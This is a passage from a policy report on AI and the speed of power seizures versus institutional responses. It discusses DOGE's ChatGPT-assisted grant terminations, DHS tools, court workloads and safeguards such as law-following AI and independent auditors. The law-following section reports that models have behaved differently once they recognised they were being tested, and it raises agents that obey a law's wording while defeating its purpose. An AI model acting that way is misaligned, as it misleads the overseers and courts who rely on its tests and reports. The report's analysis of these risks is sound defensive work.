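| Tip processing | Summarizes tips from the public | Staff can find urgent tips sooner | No |

DHS says ELITE is not high-impact because it only produces addresses in a standard format. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* cites a user guide, obtained by the news site 404 Media, that describes much more, including a map of potential deportation targets with a file on each person. If the guide is accurate, ELITE helps officers decide where to go and whom to look for, even if an officer makes the final decision.

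Officers began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025. In January 2026, ICE still had not finished its impact assessment or set up a way for people to appeal, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*.

### Choosing grants, visas and jobs to cut

In the best-documented case, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, between April 1 and 3, 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, had chosen the grants, and they admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The government said it was reducing spending and carrying out the president's orders against diversity programs and "gender ideology."

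At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), expert panels, staff and an advisory council normally reviewed grant proposals before the chair decided on them. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge McMahon ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end and that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection. She found that DOGE relied heavily on ChatGPT to explain why it linked grants to diversity (SDNY Blog). She also held that using AI did not excuse unconstitutional conduct (Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*).

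The ACLS, a federation of scholarly groups, sued with two other associations on May 1, 2025. The court ruled on May 7, 2026, 401 days after the first grant terminations. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor with a $60,000 grant for a book on a temple theft, would have finished her grant year a week before the ruling.

It is less clear how much time ChatGPT saved. A few people with a list of keywords could also have sorted 1,400 short grant descriptions quickly. DOGE probably saved more time by bypassing the experts than by using ChatGPT, although ChatGPT made it easier to write a reason for each grant without them.

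The role of AI in visa revocations is even less certain. In March 2025, Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) reported a program called "Catch and Revoke". The program would use AI to review students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* (2025). Officials told Axios they had checked records on 100,000 people and found no revocations after arrests or suspensions during the period they examined. The State Department did not directly respond to these reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote on social media that the country had "zero tolerance" for visitors who support terrorists, according to Dawn.

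The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* states that the government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas under the policy in 2025. The announcement does not show how many of those students AI identified. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* reports that DHS restored students' records on April 25 after a related effort, but the State Department declined to restore their visas.

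The evidence on dismissals is weaker still. Rozenshtein says DOGE used an AI model to sort federal workers' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. DOGE later used AI to judge from workers' weekly reports whether their work was essential. That could help officials choose whom to dismiss, but it does not prove that AI chose anyone. The health department has also reported tools that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders on diversity. These tools resemble an early, narrow version of Rozenshtein's model of a president's wishes.

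These programs show a government using AI to select large numbers of people or grants, sometimes before safeguards or court review were in place. None of them removed a court's or a parliament's power to act.

### How much time is left to save

One objection is that many seizures are already so fast that AI could hardly shorten them. The coups Luttwak studied took about 13 hours on average. In Seoul, soldiers would have entered the Assembly building only about half an hour sooner if every step that could be shortened had been ten times faster.

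AI also has less scope to shorten slow takeovers than their length suggests. Poland's governing party had to wait for seats on the constitutional court to fall vacant. Viktor Orbán already had the votes he needed, so faster drafting would have saved him weeks at most.

Public acceptance also takes time. Davidson expects that even a president with a robot army would use as little force as possible, because he would benefit if people still saw his rule as legitimate. AI would therefore probably save the most time in preparation and in mass dismissals or cancellations, and much less in the physical takeover or in persuading people to accept it.

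### Whether slow adoption protects institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI gradually. The federal record partly supports them. Brookings reports that agencies must plan their budgets a year and a half ahead, and that fewer than 3% of the technical jobs they have advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. It also suggests that linking AI to job cuts may have made staff more reluctant to use it. Even the legal scholars in Lawfare call the government's adoption of software "famously slow and clumsy".

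But a leader does not need every agency to adopt AI. In the NEH case, a few people used a commercial chatbot, and DOGE's projects do not appear in the inventories. More than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot by the end of 2025, according to an official quoted by FedScoop. Slow adoption offers more protection against robot soldiers than against chatbots, because an army would have to buy, test and deploy the robots.

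In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could speed up technology much more than human decisions or official schedules. At ten times the speed, they calculate, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A leader seizing power can avoid some delays by ignoring procurement rules and legal reviews, but a court trying to respond must still hear both sides. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that very rapid progress might prevent people from understanding what was happening in time to protect their interests.

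### Chance of success and secrecy

AI could also help a leader without saving any time, by making the seizure more likely to succeed. As an illustration, suppose a self-coup fails if any one of ten commanders refuses, and each has a 5% chance of refusing independently. The chance that all ten obey is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Replacing some of them with systems that always obey changes the odds:

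| Human commanders left | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 2 | 90% |

A president who would act only with at least an 80% chance of success would hold back if he had to rely on five human commanders, but go ahead if he had to rely on only four. The seizure itself would take just as long. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and one refusal may lead to others or have no effect. The example still shows why replacing a few people in key posts could matter more than saving several days.

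Secrecy could matter as much. Lawfare points out that people inside the government exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, while AI systems will keep official secrets by default. If a leader needs fewer people to plan a seizure, fewer people can warn a court or a journalist beforehand.

But using AI can leave records. The judge in the NEH case had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the people who ran the project. Such records can help a court establish what happened, but they can prevent a seizure only if someone outside the leader's circle can see them before he acts.

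## How AI could shorten the institutional response

AI could also speed up the institutions that have to stop a seizure of power, but some of their work is slow on purpose. A court or parliament must notice what the leader has done, establish the facts, draft a ruling or motion, decide, and get someone to enforce the decision.

| Stage | Example without AI | What AI might shorten | What stays slow |
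|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Outsiders learned how Turkey's navy scored officers 20 months after the work began | Comparing decrees and budgets as the government publishes them | Finding what the government keeps secret |
| Establishing facts | South Korea's Constitutional Court held 11 hearings over 42 days | Searching records and comparing testimony | Giving notice and hearing both sides |
| Drafting | Philippine lawmakers sued 11 days after the president's report | Legal research and writing | Checking the draft |
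| Deciding | South Korea's Assembly needed 151 votes in the chamber | Briefing members and suggesting compromises | Quorum, deliberation and voting |
| Enforcing | Yoon took almost three and a half hours to comply | Sending the decision to every office at once | Getting officials to obey |

A quorum stops a few members from acting in parliament's name. Without one, a leader could let only his supporters into the building and hold a valid vote. Deliberation gives judges and lawmakers a chance to change their minds, and hearing both sides helps a court catch false claims.

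Notice is more flexible, because it requires a fair chance to reply, not a set number of days. If government lawyers can prepare a reply in one day with AI, a court could hold its hearing sooner without being unfair to the government. But this works only if both sides have good tools, and a dismissed teacher may have much worse tools than a ministry.

### What researchers have measured

Three studies of US federal courts in 2026 suggest that AI instead gives judges more to read. All three examine civil cases in which someone other than a prisoner sues without a lawyer.

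*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) draws on records of more than 4.5 million cases. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The paper also examines 46 million docket entries, which record each motion, response, order and hearing. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries in their first 180 days than before capable chatbots existed, and they were not ending any faster.

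The researchers also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints that predated the chatbots.

Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy had no unaffected group for comparison and do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. The pattern fits that explanation, though. Self-representation rose mostly in cases that depend on writing a clear account of events, such as civil rights complaints, and hardly at all in patent or securities fraud cases. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found no rise in California's small claims courts, where the form is one page long and lawyers are not allowed to appear, so AI would save people little work.

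But AI probably explains only part of the increase. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 afterward, so about 35% of the later filings were above the old level. In a sample from two categories of case, 13.9% of the later complaints written without a court form showed signs of AI beyond the earlier baseline. If that share held everywhere, complaints with detectable AI writing would account for at most about two-fifths of the increase. Some people will have used AI in ways the test could not detect.

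Across 89 districts, cases with lawyers rose by about 36,000 (21%) between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, while self-represented cases rose by about 19,000 (86%). But measured from 2019, cases with lawyers fell by 3%, so which group seems responsible for the heavier workload depends on the starting year.

The AI-flagged complaints cited more law than the others but did no better. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest.

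These extra filings may hardly delay the first ruling on a seizure of power, because judges can hear urgent cases first. Judge Boasberg held a hearing on the Venezuelan deportations the same day lawyers sued. They would matter more after a mass dismissal like Turkey's, when tens of thousands of people could each submit a well-formatted appeal within a week. In the United States, only Congress could create more permanent federal judgeships to handle such appeals. AI could sort the appeals by urgency and group those that raise the same question, but someone would still have to weigh the evidence against each person. The members of Turkey's review commission hardly had time to do that.

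Judges and lawmakers have started using AI too. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a US appeals judge who consulted AI on the ordinary meaning of words in a law, and a French model that helps parliament deal with amendments. They also report that 20% of staff in US state legislatures were using AI and another 40% were considering it. These figures don't measure time saved. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how long similar cases or bills take with and without AI, and how many errors are made.

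### A 30-day ruling with AI

In 2017, the Philippine Supreme Court ruled on martial law 42 days after President Duterte declared it. The right-hand column illustrates how AI might shorten that time, assuming it lets lawyers sue within two days of the president's report and cuts the time from the last hearing to the ruling from 19 days to 10.

| Stage | Actual days | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration to the president's report | 2 | 2 |
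| Report to the first petition | 11 | 2 |
| Petition to the first hearing | 8 | 8 |
| Hearings | 2 | 2 |
| Last hearing to the ruling | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 42 | 24 |

Half of the 18 days are saved before the case reaches the court. The court's 30-day limit starts at filing and doesn't cover that earlier period, so an assessor should ask whether opposition lawyers, as well as judges, have good AI tools.

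The remaining 24 days would still be far too long for a seizure as quick as Fujimori's. Notice and hearings alone took ten days in the Philippines. The court could have shortened the eight days before the hearings, but that would have given the government's lawyers less time to answer.

A faster ruling would also have changed little in this case, since the court upheld martial law. AI might have helped the petitioners check Duterte's report within hours, but better fact-checking would have made little difference because the court required only probable cause.

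### Speeding up courts and Congress more than the president

In their research agenda for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and two scholars from the Institute for Law & AI suggest the other branches may need to gain AI capabilities faster than the executive. They expect AI to favor the president by default, because the executive has one leader and more tasks to automate. They ask which tools could help judges keep up, and whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft bills quickly. They also ask whether judges with expert AI would still have reason to defer to the executive's expertise.

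The proposal is more promising for courts than for Congress, because a few judges can decide a case, while hundreds of lawmakers, many of them from the president's party, must agree on a bill. President Trump's opponents in Congress lacked the votes to end his border emergency in 2019, and South Korea's Assembly at first lacked the votes to impeach Yoon. Faster drafting would not have supplied those votes. AI might still help lawmakers who already want a deal find wording they can all accept.

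The executive may also control the models and data that the other branches need. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for US federal agencies, announced a deal with the AI company Anthropic that was also open to Congress and the courts (GSA, 2025). Anthropic later refused to let the Defense Department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide autonomous weapons, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). On February 27, 2026, after Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, GSA ended the deal for all three branches, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

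The head of GSA said the agency was rejecting attempts to politicize national security work. A federal court in California paused Trump's directive on March 26 and GSA restored access, so the response took 27 days.

This is weaker evidence of executive control than it seems, because Congress and the courts were supposed to buy Claude through their own contracts and could presumably have kept paying for it on other terms. An assessor should check whether a country's courts and parliament have their own AI contracts, preferably with more than one supplier.

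AI cannot easily replace missing data. A judge cannot use even an excellent model to find out where a plane is or whom an agency has put on a list if the government withholds the records. Congress would need to pass laws that give judges and its own committees access to those records before a crisis starts.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Legislators could instead decide in advance what government AI may do, so that nobody has to stop an illegal act after it has begun. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes requiring AI agents, which can carry out computer work on their own, to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to use illegal methods when carrying out lawful ones. The requirement would apply first to government jobs in which lawbreaking could seriously threaten life or liberty, and agencies could use only agents that had passed a test.

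One of their examples shows why a fast court may not be enough. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine that a prisoner must take every day. The prisoner calls his lawyer, who can't call back until the next day, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can at least sue a human warden, but if an AI agent runs the prison, there may be nobody to sue. An agent that refused to forge the note would prevent the harm without a court having to act.

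The agent also has no fear of prison or disgrace. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that few participants disputed that lawsuits and prosecutions would deter government AI less than they deter human officials.

The main objection is that someone must decide what the law requires when people disagree. The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. An AI agent that accepted them all would obey any president with a compliant lawyer, while one that rejected them might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle which approach agents should take. They consider having agents predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. They also worry that a single judge could change how every agent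 behaves, and suggest giving such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

AI agents would be useful even if they refused only clearly illegal orders. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that Yoon told troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, and an agent would not need a subtle theory of law to refuse that order. The same agent would probably have obeyed Hitler's Enabling Act, because German judges accepted it. It would probably also have obeyed Orbán's constitutional amendments. Law-following AI would therefore protect a country much better against a self-coup than against a takeover in which every step is legal.

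Another objection, a technical one, is that an agent may follow the law during tests and break it later, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls "performative compliance". In some experiments, models recognized that researchers were testing them and changed their behavior. A single test before deployment is therefore weak evidence that an agent will obey the law, and the paper recommends continued monitoring and limits on what agents can do. An agent might also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, which is how many gradual takeovers work.

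Finally, a leader could order engineers to remove the safeguard or switch to a supplier that never had one. The dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may drop a company over the limits the company sets. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many protections but argues that removing some of them needs more than one person's consent. A law could require the safeguard from every supplier and require approval from outside the executive for any change to it. A leader who bypassed that approval would openly break the law before giving the agents any illegal order, so courts and parliament would have earlier warning.

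### AI that obeys courts and reports to legislators

Another question on Lawfare's agenda is whether engineers could build government AI to comply with court orders automatically. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an ordinary court order may not help, because an agent loyal only to an official could still break the law if the official was unlikely to be punished. An agent designed to comply could check for new orders and stop the actions they prohibit within seconds. It might have stopped an agency from preparing more deportation flights, but it could not have turned around a plane whose pilots kept flying.

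Court orders can be unclear, as in the deportation case, or wrong. If compliance were automatic, one mistaken judge could halt a national program before anyone could appeal. Limiting automatic compliance to a pause would reduce this danger, because an appeals court could lift the pause just as quickly. Officials would still have to carry out anything more complicated, such as returning property.

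Government AI could also send live reports to a parliamentary committee or alert it to possible abuses. Parliament would then notice a seizure sooner, and noticing may be the longest delay in a secret purge. In Turkey, a committee could have learned in 2016, instead of 2018, that the navy was scoring officers.

But live reports could expose secret operations, and a government that controls the AI could edit them. Lawfare raises the possibility of a separate AI auditor that checks the system without revealing sensitive information. For example, the auditor could tell legislators only that an agency had begun scoring thousands of officials by their relatives' bank accounts. For this to work, someone outside the executive would have to run the auditor and be able to inspect the original records.

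### Powers that lapse and actions that wait

A ratification window can also apply to an automated system. Suppose a law lets the government use AI to freeze bank accounts during an emergency, but only for 21 days unless parliament votes to continue. Engineers could make the system stop after 21 days without such a vote, so no official would have to choose between obeying the law and obeying the president. Parliament, not the president, should control the renewal, because otherwise an official could change the deadline.

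The power might then lapse during a real emergency because lawmakers could not meet. A small committee like Germany's could approve one short extension. But the deadline would not limit the power if the legislature approved every request to renew it, as El Salvador's does.

A waiting period delays an action without ending the power to take it. It is most useful for decisions that AI can make in bulk and that courts can't easily undo, such as deporting people or destroying election records. For example, a law could require the government to wait three days between an automated decision to deport someone and the flight, and to notify the person and a court at the start of that period.

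In the earlier illustration of a tenfold speed-up, the seizure took 9.5 days and the response took 12. A three-day waiting period would lengthen the seizure to 12.5 days. The institution would then finish responding half a day before the seizure was complete, without working any faster.

Delay can also lead to deaths. A government under cyberattack may have only minutes to disconnect a power station, and an officer helping a coup should not keep his weapons for three days. The best solution is to allow temporary steps immediately and delay only permanent ones. For example, a government could take away an officer's weapons today and wait to dismiss him. The Venice Commission took a similar view of the dismissals in Turkey.

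Some permanent actions will still be urgent. The law could let a named official skip the waiting period after recording the reason and notifying a court. An official who had to do this for each of 100,000 dismissals would lose much of the time AI had saved.
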